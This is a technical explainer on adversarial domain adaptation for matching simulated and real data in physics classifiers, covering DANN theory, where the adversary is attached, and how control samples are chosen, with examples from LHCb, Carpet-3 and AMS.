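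Training a DANN is usually less extreme, because the class loss and the adversary's own curvature pull the weights towards a solution. Acuna and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a reversal layer can still lose its guarantee of converging to an equilibrium unless the learning rate stays below a limit. They replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient at several points before each step. In their experiments, these methods improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations.

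The strength of the adversary affects stability too. Fatkhullin trained a classifier to recognise Higgs bosons produced with top quarks, using two simulations of the background as the two domains. In a scan of λ from 0 to 2, training converged below 1 but gave unsatisfactory results on the second simulation, and it did not converge between 1.5 and 2. (One run at λ = 2 did work, with an adversary that saw signal events as well as background.)

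### What a domain loss of ln 2 can mean

Dzhappuev and colleagues describe the ideal network as one that tells the domains apart with 50% accuracy and identifies particles with fair accuracy. Both conditions are necessary. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, point out that an encoder could output the same constant for every input, which would match the domains perfectly but make the features useless.

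A domain loss near ln 2 has two possible explanations, even when the classifier performs well. The simulated and real features may have the same distribution, or the adversary may be too small, too slow or too badly trained to find a difference between them. For example, an adversary that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs would stay at chance on the artificial pairs of variables from the IceCube test, because those pairs differed between the domains only in their correlations.

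A loss above ln 2 means that the adversary has not yet adapted to recent changes in the encoder, because it could always reach ln 2 by outputting ½ for every example.

The remedy is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on its features to predict the domain, using the procedure of Lopez-Paz and Oquab. The encoder was not trained to mislead this new classifier. *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (2022) describes such a check on recordings of brain activity from several datasets. After each pass through the training data, the researchers fitted a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, to the current features to predict which dataset they came from. At higher values of λ, the information about the dataset declined during training. The researchers also trained an adversary at λ = 0, where it served only as a monitor and had no effect on the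 encoder. This adversary could identify the dataset throughout training, whereas the accuracy of adversaries that did affect the encoder fell to chance.

A naive Bayes classifier ignores correlations between features, so it can miss differences that appear only in those correlations. Several different classifiers that all stay near 50% accuracy are better evidence than one.

### The theory behind the method

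The idea of hiding the domain comes from a theorem about how much worse a classifier can do in a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, for every classifier h in a given family H,

ε_real(h) ≤ ε_sim(h) + ½ · d(sim, real) + J.

Here ε_sim(h) and ε_real(h) are the fractions of simulated and real examples that h gets wrong. In a DANN, H is the set of rules the label predictor can express, and the theorem applies to the features the encoder produces.

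The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between simulated and real examples. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in H.

J is the best achievable joint error: the smallest value of ε_sim + ε_real that any single classifier in H can reach. (Ben-David and colleagues call it λ, but it has nothing to do with the adversary's strength.)

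The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves J.

1. On real data, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_real(h) is at most ε_real(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on real data.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on simulated data plus ½ · d.
3. On simulated data, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. So that rate is at most ε_sim(h) + ε_sim(h*).

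Adding these up gives the bound, with ε_sim(h*) + ε_real(h*) = J.

The adversary provides an estimate of d. If a domain classifier has error rate e on equal numbers of simulated and real examples, the estimate is 2 · (1 − 2e), which is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect separation. In the constructed example, the adversary got 75% right from feature B, so e = 0.25 and the estimated divergence is 1. The whole bound can be worked out for that example:

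| Features passed on | Simulated error | ½ · divergence | Best joint error | Bound on real error | Actual real error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B (classifier follows B) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Hiding B raises the error on simulated data but removes the divergence, so the bound falls, and so does the actual error. The encoder minimises L_class to reduce the error on simulated data and maximises L_domain to reduce the divergence. Cross-entropies replace error rates in these losses because they have useful gradients.

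The quality of the divergence estimate depends on the adversary. Zhao and colleagues note that an adversary limited to constant answers would find zero divergence between any two domains. For the theorem to hold, the adversary must be able to represent every disagreement between two label predictors. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest a design that could do this, in which two copies of the label predictor feed a small network that learns whether their answers differ. Most DANNs use a few ordinary layers instead, and Ganin and colleagues admit that their choice was arbitrary.

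The bound explains the design, but it is far too loose to guarantee anything about a real network. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a further term,

4 · √[(2v · ln 2m + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. With 100,000 examples, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 2, while no error rate can exceed 1.

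A more serious gap is that the training cannot control J, because measuring J requires labels for real data, which a DANN does not have. *Deep Domain Adaptation under Deep Label Scarcity* (2018) states explicitly that J never influences the updates. Acuna and colleagues follow the usual practice of assuming that J is negligible.

That assumption is often reasonable for the raw inputs. If a person can recognise a cat in both simulated and real photographs, some classifier probably can too. But the bound applies to the encoder's features, and discarding information can never lower J. In the constructed example, hiding B raised J from 0.25 to 0.30 because B was somewhat useful on simulated data. Zhao and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which J rises from 0 to 1 while the features of the two domains match perfectly. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*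 (2021) acknowledges the problem but still assumes that J stays small, since it is unclear how much J grows in practice.

Researchers can measure J on benchmarks that withhold the target labels only during adaptation. The usual procedure, described in *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), is to freeze the encoder and train one linear classifier on its features with labels from both domains. J is twice that classifier's average error over the two domains. On photographs of objects from different sources, *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that a DANN had a larger joint error than a network without adaptation. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that adversarial training made features transfer better between domains but separate the classes less well.

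Physicists who have no labels for their real events can measure J only between two simulations, such as the pair that Perdue and colleagues used at MINERvA.

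## Where to attach the adversary

A standard DANN attaches its adversary to the encoder's features, but an adversary can take its input from any stage of the network, from the raw input to the final score. The choice of stage determines what training pushes to match between simulated and real data, and therefore what information the classifier might lose.

### The internal features

The features are a natural default place to attach the adversary because the label predictor works entirely from them. If they have the same distribution in both domains, so does any score computed from them. An adversary attached there can also be small. In Kharuk's air-shower network, it takes as input the 32 numbers that summarise a whole event and has a single hidden layer.

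But the task does not always require matching every feature. For example, in Kharuk's physics mismatch, the signal falls off faster with distance. A network can correct for this only if its features record how fast the signal falls, which also reveals the domain. After adapting the network successfully, Kharuk trained a new linear classifier to predict the domain from the frozen features. It was right 94% of the time, compared with 83% with features from a network trained without an adversary. Yet the predictions had become reliable in both domains, and adaptation had cut the distance between the estimated and true energy spectra from 0.143 to 0.014.

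One way to protect useful information is to add a decoder that rebuilds the input from the features. *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* does this for a regression task, estimating soil properties from radar signals, and reports better agreement with measured values than a plain DANN. The drawback is that the features must keep some of the simulation's artefacts for the decoder to rebuild simulated signals accurately.

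### The classifier's output

The adversary could take only the classifier's predictions as input, since those are what matter. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer developed this approach in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016) for nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the data but that the experiment is not trying to measure. A nuisance parameter Z can be continuous, such as an energy calibration. The choice between simulated and real data is a special case in which Z has two values.

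The goal is a classifier whose score s is a pivot, meaning that its distribution does not depend on Z:

p(s | Z = z) = p(s | Z = z′) for all s, z and z′.

The adversary receives the classifier's score and estimates the probability of each value of Z. For a continuous Z, Louppe and colleagues used an adversary whose outputs describe a mixture of five bell curves. The adversary's loss, L_Z, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability (or probability density) it gave the true value. The classifier minimises L_class − λ · L_Z while the adversary minimises L_Z, so the objective has the same form as in a DANN.

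Louppe and colleagues also proved when a classifier can be both as accurate as possible and independent of Z. The argument uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty:

1. The lowest possible class loss is H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the class Y that remains when the input X is known.
2. The best adversary's loss is H(Z | s), the uncertainty about Z that remains when the score is known. This is at most H(Z), and it equals H(Z) only if the score and Z are independent.
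3. With λ = 1 and the best adversary, L_class − L_Z is therefore at least H(Y | X) − H(Z). A classifier that reaches this minimum has both properties.

The proof assumes sufficiently flexible networks and does not show that training will find the minimum. Sometimes no classifier can reach that minimum, because Z changes where the boundary between the classes should lie. In a toy example, Louppe and colleagues centred one class at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1 + z). The classes are easy to separate when z is large and harder when they lie close together, so an accurate classifier's scores depend on z. Adversarial training made the score distributions nearly identical for different values of z, but made the classifier somewhat less accurate. In such cases, λ sets the balance between accuracy and independence.

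A less accurate classifier can still give a better measurement. Louppe and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets, with Z indicating whether an average of 50 other collisions overlapped the event. They applied the adversary only to the scores of ordinary jets, because these were the background, which the search needed to predict reliably. They then measured the search's expected statistical significance, allowing for uncertainty about the overlap. The peak significance was 7 without an adversary and about 7.8 with λ = 10. At λ = 500 the peak fell because the classifier had become too inaccurate.

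Those events were all simulated, with known values of Z. The same approach can make a classifier less sensitive to the choice between theoretical models, though this brings its own problems. It can also make a classifier less sensitive to the difference between simulated and real data, as in an analysis at ATLAS, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider.

An output-level adversary lets the encoder keep information that reveals the domain, as long as the score does not reveal it. This would suit Kharuk's physics mismatch, although Kharuk did not test it. However, a score contains very little information, so simulated and real scores can have the same distribution even if many of the real examples are misclassified.

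### Separate encoders for simulated and real data

In a standard DANN, one encoder has to process both domains. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, argued that this can make training difficult, and proposed a separate encoder for each. Their method, ADDA, has two stages:

1. Train an encoder and a label predictor on labelled simulation, without an adversary.
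2. Copy the encoder and freeze the original. Then train the copy on real examples until an adversary cannot distinguish its features from those that the original produces for simulated examples.

Stage 2 trains the copy to minimise the domain loss with swapped labels, which is the mean of −ln(1 − q) over real examples. To classify a real example, the program passes it through the copy and then through the label predictor from stage 1.

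ADDA cannot reduce accuracy on simulated data, because the original encoder and label predictor stay fixed. It also lets researchers adapt a classifier they have already trained. However, no class labels constrain the copy in stage 2, so it could give real apples the features of simulated pears and still mislead the adversary. Tzeng and colleagues warn of such degenerate solutions and make them less likely by starting the copy from the original encoder's weights.

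On images of digits, ADDA's improvement over gradient reversal varied a lot. A classifier trained on USPS and tested on MNIST, both collections of handwritten digits, was 57.1% accurate without adaptation, 73.0% with gradient reversal and 90.1% with ADDA. For a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on MNIST, the figures were 60.1%, 73.9% and 76.0%.

A harder test used colour photographs of 19 kinds of object as the source domain and depth images as the target. Average accuracy rose from 13.9% to 21.1%, and accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%. But accuracy fell for pillows and nightstands, and it stayed at zero for three classes. ADDA starts from the original classifier, so it may be unable to improve accuracy on a class that the classifier always gets wrong.

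Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Attention and Adversarial Transfer Networks for Sim-to-Real Cross-Orientation Wireless Sensing*, used this approach to recognise four human activities, such as sitting and falling, from reflected radio waves. They trained the first encoder on 3,000 simulated recordings and adapted the copy with 16 unlabelled real ones. Accuracy on 480 real recordings rose from 88.33% to 95%. The real data came from three people in one laboratory set-up, so the result gives little evidence of how well 16 recordings would represent a more varied target domain.

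If a few real labels exist, a third stage can use them. In *Transfer to Sky*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted an encoder this way for a regression task, predicting radio signal strength along drone routes. They then froze the encoder and trained the remaining layers on a small number of real measurements.

### Features combined with the predicted class

An adversary that receives only features compares the two domains as a whole, so when each class forms its own cluster, training can align a real cluster with the wrong simulated one. *CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of real cars ending up with the features of simulated bicycles.

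In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this with a conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN). Its adversary receives the product of each feature and each class probability from the label predictor. For example, if the features are (2, 1) and the class probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), the adversary's input is (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1).

Multiplying the features by the class probabilities makes differences within each class easier to find. Suppose a single feature equals +2 for simulated apples and −2 for simulated pears, but +1 and −1 for real ones. With equal numbers of each fruit, the feature averages zero in both domains, so an adversary that only compared averages would find no difference. If the label predictor is confident and correct, the feature times the apple probability averages 1 in simulation and 0.5 in real data, and the feature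 times the pear probability averages −1 and −0.5. Appending the class probabilities to the features instead would not reveal this difference in the averages, and it worked poorly when Long and colleagues tried it.

However, CDAN does not give the adversary any new information, because the label predictor computes the class probabilities from the same features. If real apples had exactly the features of simulated pears, and real pears those of simulated apples, the label predictor would misclassify both, but the products would still match perfectly. CDAN can help a limited adversary detect misaligned clusters, but not a complete swap.

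Wrong predictions can also interfere with the adversary's training, so Long and colleagues give uncertain examples less weight. The weight is 1 + e^(−H), where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the class probabilities. A certain prediction has a weight of 2, while a completely uncertain one has a weight of 1.5 with two classes and about 1.02 with 65. The adjustment is therefore mild in a typical search for signal among background, which has only two classes.

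CDAN with this weighting beat a standard DANN by more on datasets with more classes:

| Dataset | Classes | No adaptation | DANN | CDAN with weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 12 | 80.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| Office-31 | 31 | 76.1% | 82.2% | 87.7% |
| Office-Home | 65 | 46.1% | 57.6% | 65.8% |

The domains in Office-Home also look less alike, so the number of classes may not be the only reason. Still, the pattern suggests that a two-class problem benefits less. The weighted method is still used. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies it to data from quantum systems.

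CDAN does not solve label shift either. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that when class proportions differ between the domains, a CDAN that achieves perfect matching must make errors, just as a DANN must.

### The inputs

Researchers can also attach the adversary to the inputs themselves. A second network, the generator, alters the simulated examples to make them look real, and researchers train an ordinary classifier on the altered examples with their original labels. They can inspect the altered examples directly and use the same dataset for several tasks.

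Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, called their version SimGAN. For each simulated image x, the generator R minimises

−ln q(R(x)) + λ · Σ |R(x) − x|,

where q is the adversary's estimate of the probability that the altered image is real, and the sum runs over pixels. The first term makes the image look real, while the second penalises changes to it. Here λ protects the label, so a *larger* value means less adaptation.

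Shrivastava and colleagues tested SimGAN on a regression task, estimating where a person is looking from an image of one eye. Training on the altered images instead of the original simulated ones cut the mean error on real images from 11.2 to 7.8 degrees. To check that the labels were still correct, they marked the centre of the pupil by hand in 100 simulated images and their altered versions. The centre had moved by an average of 1.1 pixels in images 55 pixels wide.

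Some generators preserve labels less well. The adversary only requires an image to look real, so a generator could turn a drawing of a cat into a realistic photograph of a dog. Label shift makes this more likely. If a simulation contains 50 apples and 50 pears but the orchard's fruit is 90% apples, the generator can match the orchard only by making 40 of the pears look like apples, and the classifier then learns from 40 images of apples labelled "pear".

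Hoffman and colleagues added two safeguards in CyCADA. In the first, another generator translates the altered image back, and training penalises any difference from the original. This doesn't guarantee that the altered image keeps its class, because one generator could turn every 3 into a 5 and the other could turn it back. The second safeguard is a fixed classifier, trained on the simulation, which should assign the same class before and after translation. That classifier makes mistakes, especially on images unlike its training data.

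The CyCADA results show that input-level and feature-level adversaries can complement each other. A classifier trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits was 67.1% accurate without adaptation, 70.3% with an input-level adversary alone and 90.4% with both. When a network trained on synthetic street scenes had to label each pixel of real ones, CyCADA raised its accuracy from 54% to 82%. A network trained on labelled real images reached 93%.

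Later work still reports translations that make labels wrong. *Image Translation with Kernel Prediction Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes translations that turn pixels of one object into another. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, found that methods for turning daytime scenes into night scenes often add traffic signs and vehicles. *FD-DB* (2026) explains that the translation is too loosely constrained without matching pairs of synthetic and real images, and proposes limiting the generator to adjustments such as exposure. Changes that make labels wrong could be much harder to spot in a physics dataset, because nobody can judge by eye whether an altered shower still looks like a gamma ray.

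### One adversary or several

Many detectors produce data at more than one level, such as the pulse in each station and the pattern across all stations, and each level can have its own adversary. Kharuk tested this on the air-shower regression task by combining the pulse-shape and physics mismatches while keeping the energy spectra the same.

The network reduces each station's pulse to six numbers, then combines the numbers from all nine stations with the stations' positions to produce the 32-number event summary. An event-level adversary takes this summary as input. A station-level adversary takes the six numbers from one station at a time, without that station's distance from the shower.

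Without adaptation, the mean energy error was 0.15. A single event-level adversary with strength λ = 0.01 reduced it to 0.065 and brought the spectrum distance to 0.009. This adversary worked well for λ between about 0.005 and 0.02. Kharuk then added a station-level adversary, searched over combinations of the two strengths, and found that the best strength for the added adversary was zero.

That result could mean that the two adversaries interfered with each other, or that the second was unnecessary. To find out, Kharuk blocked the event-level adversary's gradient from reaching the pulse encoder, which left the station-level adversary as the only adversary shaping it. The spectrum distance roughly tripled, so the station-level adversary was a poor substitute for the event-level one even without interference.

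The formula for the pulse area shows why. Suppose a shower of energy 1 reaches two stations, 400 and 1,600 metres from its axis. In the simulation, their pulse areas are 8,000 and 125. In the "real" data, where the signal falls off faster with distance, they are about 11,300 and 88. Applying the simulation's formula to each real pulse separately gives an energy of 1.15 from the near station and 0.85 from the far one, which average to the correct value of 1. A network given both pulses and both distances can therefore work out the energy without knowing in advance how fast the signal falls off.

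A station-level adversary cannot use this relationship. A small pulse might come from a distant station, a weak shower or a faster fall-off, and the adversary cannot distinguish these cases. It can only push the encoder to make pulses from the two domains look alike, which distorts information the network needs to estimate the energy. Hiding the pulse-shape mismatch alone does no harm, because the shape carries no information about energy. But an adversary that receives only part of an event cannot separate such an artefact from a real physical difference.

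Using separate adversaries for features and predictions can lead to the same problem. Long and colleagues point out that the two adversaries can miss differences between simulated and real data in how features and predictions are related, so CDAN uses one adversary that takes both as input.

A local adversary is still useful when the artefact is known to be local. Shrivastava and colleagues had their adversary classify small patches of an image, because one that classified the whole image led the generator to add unrealistic details. A separate penalty on changes protected the rest of the image. For a detector with several possible errors, Kharuk's result favours starting with one adversary that takes the whole event as input, although that result comes from a single toy experiment.

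| What the adversary reads | What it needs | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal features (DANN) | Labelled simulation and unlabelled real data with similar class proportions | Removing information that the classifier needs |
| Classifier's output (pivot) | Examples with known values of the nuisance parameter, or known domains | Scores that match overall but are wrong for individual examples |
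| Features from separate encoders (ADDA) | A classifier that already works fairly well on real data | Matching real examples to the wrong simulated class |
| Features multiplied by class probabilities (CDAN) | Mostly correct predictions on real data | Reinforcing wrong predictions |
| Inputs altered by a generator (SimGAN, CyCADA) | A way to check that labels survive the alteration | Changing an example's true class but not its label |
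| Part of an event, such as one station | Good evidence that the mismatch is a local artefact | Hiding a real physical difference |

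## Choosing the data that the adversary sees

Adversarial training hides any difference between the adversary's two samples, including a difference in class mix or energy range, so the samples should differ only in that one is simulated and the other is real. In some problems, the adversary therefore can't use the data that train the label predictor.

### When class and domain coincide

The hardest case is a search at LHCb for a tau lepton decaying into three muons, which are lighter relatives of the tau. Under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, this decay should almost never happen, so observing it would point to new physics (CERN Courier, 2016). For the same reason, nobody has real examples to train on. In 2015 LHCb physicists turned the search into the public competition that required a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D below 0.09.

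In the "Flavours of Physics" challenge, the training signal was simulated and the background was real, so a classifier could score well just by recognising simulation. The background came from collisions in which the three particles' combined mass was too far from the tau's mass for them to be signal, according to the organisers' summary (Likhomanneko, Chrząszcz and colleagues, *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*).

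Gaitan (2016), in *Data Doping Solution for "Flavour of Physics" challenge*, reached an AUC of 0.99999 by using every available variable, including the badly simulated ones, and the reconstructed mass. The mass helped because the real background had a gap around the tau's mass, where the signal lay. But real background also occurs at the tau's mass, so neither the mass nor the flaws in the simulation would help identify the signal in an actual search.

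An adversary attached to this training sample would not help. Suppose that the sample has equal numbers of signal and background events, and that the label predictor and the adversary are equally capable. They then have the same task, because the signal events are exactly the simulated ones. L_domain equals L_class, and the encoder minimises

L_class − λ · L_domain = (1 − λ) · L_class.

No value of λ removes only the artefacts. The best encoder keeps everything that separates signal from background, including artefacts, when λ is below 1, and discards all of it when λ is above 1.

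### Training the adversary on a control decay

The solution is to train the adversary on the competition's control decay, which physicists understand well and for which they have both real and simulated data. In this decay, a D_s meson, which contains a charm quark, turns into a pion and a φ meson, and the φ meson then decays into two muons. Like the signal, the control decay leaves three charged tracks that start from one point.

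The real control events were mixed with background, so the organisers used sPlot, a method that fits the distribution of the reconstructed mass and gives each event a weight. With those weights, the distributions of other variables approximate those of D_s decays alone. Both of the adversary's samples then contain the same decay, and the adversary can no longer use the difference between signal and background to tell simulated events from real ones.

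The organisers listed gradient reversal among the promising ideas from the competition. Ustyuzhanin, one of the organisers, later tested it on the competition's data with Ryzhikov in *Domain adaptation with gradient reversal for MC/real data calibration* (2018). In *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics* (2019), Baalouch, Poli and colleagues compared a DANN with an ordinary network of the same size, which had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They computed the class loss on the competition's training data and the domain loss on 8,205 simulated and 322,942 weighted real control events. The DANN lowered D from 0.19 to 0.06, which met the competition's limit, but accuracy fell from 88.1% to 84.0%.

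Baalouch and colleagues measured accuracy on simulated signal and real background, where using an artefact gives more correct answers. Some of the four points of lost accuracy could therefore be an advantage that the ordinary network would never have had on real tau decays.

Gaitan used the control decay without an adversary, in a method called data doping. It adds a few thousand *simulated* control events to the training set and labels them as background. Simulation artefacts then appear in both classes, so a classifier that treats them as a sign of signal makes more errors. The method works with any classifier, including the boosted decision trees that Gaitan used, which combine many small decision trees and have no encoder to receive a reversed gradient. But simulated control events also share genuine features with the signal, so labelling too many of them as background could teach the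 classifier to ignore those features as well. Gaitan searched over the number of added events and the number of trees, and did best with 3,960 events.

| Method | Separating simulated signal from real background | D on the control decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network (Baalouch and colleagues) | 88.1% accuracy | 0.19 |
| DANN (Baalouch and colleagues) | 84.0% accuracy | 0.06 |
| All variables and reconstructed mass (Gaitan) | AUC 0.99999 | 0.22 |
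| Data doping (Gaitan) | AUC 0.989 | 0.087 |

These figures can't show whether a DANN or data doping works better, because accuracy and AUC are different measures. Both methods met the limit on D, and the DANN did so by a wider margin.

### Passing the control test while using artefacts

Louppe and Head (2016), in *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications*, showed that a classifier can pass the control test and still rely on artefacts if some input distinguishes control events from signal events. It can use the artefacts on events that look like signal and ignore them on events that look like the control decay. D describes only the control decay, so Baalouch and colleagues go too far in concluding that any signal their network found would count directly as a discovery.

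Louppe and Head's toy example has three inputs: an artefact, a genuine feature, and a variable that differs only between training and control events. They trained 2,000 small random decision trees and chose the one with the best AUC among those with D below 0.09. Its D was 0.058. Its AUC was 0.986 on simulated signal and real background, but only 0.910 on real signal and real background. Nobody had designed the tree to exploit the artefact and still meet the limit on D, but selecting for a high AUC and a low D was enough to produce that result.

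Some competitors passed the test with a simple formula. Gaitan demonstrated the trick by replacing each score p with

p′ = 0.99 · p^5000 + 0.01 · (a random number).

Raising the scores to the power 5,000 turns 0.99999 into 0.95 but 0.999 into 0.007. Control events had slightly lower scores than signal events, so nearly all of them ended up close to zero in both simulated and real data. D fell from 0.22 to 0.009, while the AUC stayed at 0.99999. Gaitan called the resulting classifier useless for physics. According to Likhomanenko and colleagues, the entries in first and third place used this kind of trick.

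A DANN could have the same flaw. If its adversary receives only control events, the domain loss does not penalise an artefact that the encoder passes on only for events unlike the control decay. One precaution is to leave out inputs that identify the decay, such as the reconstructed mass, as Gaitan did for data doping. Another, which the organisers proposed after the competition, is to compare the classifier's scores on simulated signal and simulated control events. If the scores differ greatly, good agreement on the control decay is weak evidence about the signal.

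Louppe and Head wrote down the assumption behind using a control decay to correct the simulation of the signal:

p_real(x) / p_sim(x) ≈ p_real,control(x) / p_sim,control(x).

The left side is for the signal and the right side is for the control decay. The simulation must make the same errors for both. Nobody can check this directly if the signal decay has never been observed.

LHCb's latest search for the decay still uses the same control decay, but no adversary. In *Search for τ−→μ−μ+μ− decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data*, the LHCb collaboration (2026) describes two boosted-tree classifiers, again with simulated signal and real background. The physicists used the control decay to weight the simulation so that it matched real data in kinematics (energies, momenta and directions) and detector response. In *Search for the lepton-flavour violating decay τ−→μ−μ+μ− at LHCb with Run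 2*, Riccardi (2026) adds that the classifiers were trained on the weighted events. The scores of real and simulated control events still differed slightly, so the physicists corrected for the differences and included the statistical uncertainty of the corrections in the final result.

### Building the two samples

For a new problem, researchers can prepare the adversary's data in four steps:

1. Choose real events that resemble the ones the classifier will be used on and whose composition is known or well estimated.
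2. Simulate the same processes, then apply the same reconstruction software and selection.
3. Weight the simulated events so that their class proportions and kinematics match those of the real events.
4. Hold back some real events from all training, and use them for the final comparison of scores.

The weight for each group of events is the group's share of the real sample divided by its share of the simulated one. If a simulation is half signal and half background but the real sample is 80% signal, each signal event gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and each background event 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of events, which is (Σw)² / Σw², so 200,000 simulated events with these weights are statistically equivalent to about 147,000 unweighted ones.

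The weights should correct differences that have a known cause other than simulation error, such as an energy spectrum chosen for convenience. Training a domain classifier on the inputs beforehand can reveal unexpected differences of this kind. Correcting them at this stage is much easier than working out later why the DANN performs badly.

### Carpet-3: matching the energy spectrum

At Carpet-3, the first choice of simulated data made the adversary's task easy. The physicists had simulated about as many showers between 1 and 10 PeV (1 PeV is 10¹⁵ electronvolts) as between 0.1 and 1 PeV, so that the classifier would have enough energetic examples to learn from. In nature, however, the number of showers falls steeply with energy. Dzhappuev and colleagues found that the network could easily separate simulated from real events by energy, and by the closely related shower size, an estimate of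 the number of particles in the shower.

They kept the original simulation of 426,981 gamma-ray and proton events for the class loss. For the domain loss, they made a separate set of 78,911 simulated proton events whose shower sizes had the same distribution as those in the real data. They left out simulated gamma rays because they expected very few in the real data.

To measure the effect, they trained the same network with the domain loss set to zero and compared the scores using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

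Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the fractions of each sample in score bin i. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Adaptation reduced the divergence between real events and simulated protons about 15-fold. The score distributions that they published for this comparison come from real events that had also been used to train the adversary, so an independent sample might agree less well.

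Agreement with simulated protons matters because the physicists used them to predict how many background events would pass as gamma rays. It does not show what fraction of real gamma rays the network recognises. The physicists took that fraction, the efficiency, entirely from simulation, and the domain loss did not include simulated gamma rays. If the true efficiency were half the simulated one, the upper limits on the gamma-ray flux would have to be twice as high.

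Overall agreement can also hide differences among the highest scores. Between about 180 and 320 TeV, 55 events passed as gamma rays where the physicists expected 8. They did not interpret the excess as a real gamma-ray flux, because the simulation may not accurately model which low-energy showers the detector records and reconstructs. The 47 extra events are only 0.03% of the 161,076 real events, far too few to noticeably affect a comparison of whole score distributions.

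Matching the shower sizes also left a known difference, since the real sample contained nuclei heavier than protons. Showers from heavier nuclei tend to contain more muons, so muon content could still help the adversary identify real events. Training would then push the encoder somewhat towards removing this information, even though the classifier needs it to recognise gamma rays. Dzhappuev and colleagues chose protons because they are harder than heavier nuclei to distinguish from gamma rays, which makes them a cautious choice for estimating background but not necessarily the best choice for the adversary.

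### AMS: using the application data themselves

For the AMS heavy-nuclei network, Liu and colleagues gave the adversary real events of the kind they wanted to classify. The real sample was 160,000 flight events that had passed the phosphorus selection, and the simulated sample was the classifier's own training data. Using these events avoids assuming that a control process has the same simulation errors as the process under study, but it makes the class proportions in the real sample harder to match.

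The physicists did match the distribution of rigidity, a particle's momentum divided by its charge, by filtering the simulated events. They did not match the class proportions, so the flight sample still had a larger share of phosphorus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could give away the domain and lead training to suppress useful information, and that they have yet to evaluate how much it affected their results. (The next section covers the theory of unequal class proportions.)

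The adversary's final AUC was 0.515, close to chance, but this was calculated on the events used in adversarial training. A more convincing test used the detector's top layer, which measures a nucleus's charge before it reaches the material where most of the background arises. A sulphur nucleus that breaks up below this layer still registers there as sulphur. The network did not receive the top layer's charge measurement, so the physicists could use it to make an independent estimate of the background in flight data. Selecting on the network's score removed roughly 35% to 50% of that background while keeping 80% to 90% of the phosphorus.

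This is direct evidence that the classifier works on real events. The Carpet-3 physicists could not obtain such evidence for gamma rays. It does not show how much the adversary contributed, because a network trained without one might also have removed much of the background. The training also left some mismatch between real and simulated events, since the same score threshold still performed slightly differently on the two.

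### Impure, small and distant control samples

Background in a real control sample can let the adversary distinguish real events from simulated ones even if the simulation of the control process is perfect. Suppose that 20% of the real events are a background that the simulated sample lacks, and that the features identify it perfectly. An adversary that labels those events real and everything else simulated is right for all of the simulated events and 20% of the real ones, or 60% overall if the samples are the same size. To reduce that to 50%, the encoder would have to remove the features that distinguish this background from the control process, but the classifier needs those features if the same background occurs in the application data.

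One remedy is to simulate the background too and add it in the right proportion. Another is to subtract it with sPlot weights, but as sweights' *Factorization test* explains, these are valid only if the variable used in the fit is independent of the variable under study, both within the signal and within the background. If background events with a higher mass also tend to have a higher momentum, weights from a mass fit will distort the momentum distribution. When the adversary receives dozens of variables, the fit variable must be independent of all of them and of their combinations.

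sPlot weights can also be negative. A negative weight reverses an event's contribution to the domain loss, so the adversary is rewarded for getting that event wrong. Large batches make this less troublesome, because positive weights on similar events can outweigh the negative ones.

A small control sample causes different problems. In the LHCb competition, real control events outnumbered simulated ones by 39 to 1. Without reweighting or balanced batches, an adversary could be right 97.5% of the time by labelling every event real, which would give the encoder no useful information. Giving both domains the same total weight fixes the imbalance but adds no simulated events. With few examples, the adversary may memorise individual events, and the encoder then learns to hide their peculiarities instead of the simulation's general errors.

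Small samples limit the final test as well. Holding back 30% of the 8,205 simulated control events provides about 2,460 for the test. With the same number of real events, the accuracy of a new domain classifier that performs at chance has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a difference that raises accuracy to 51%.

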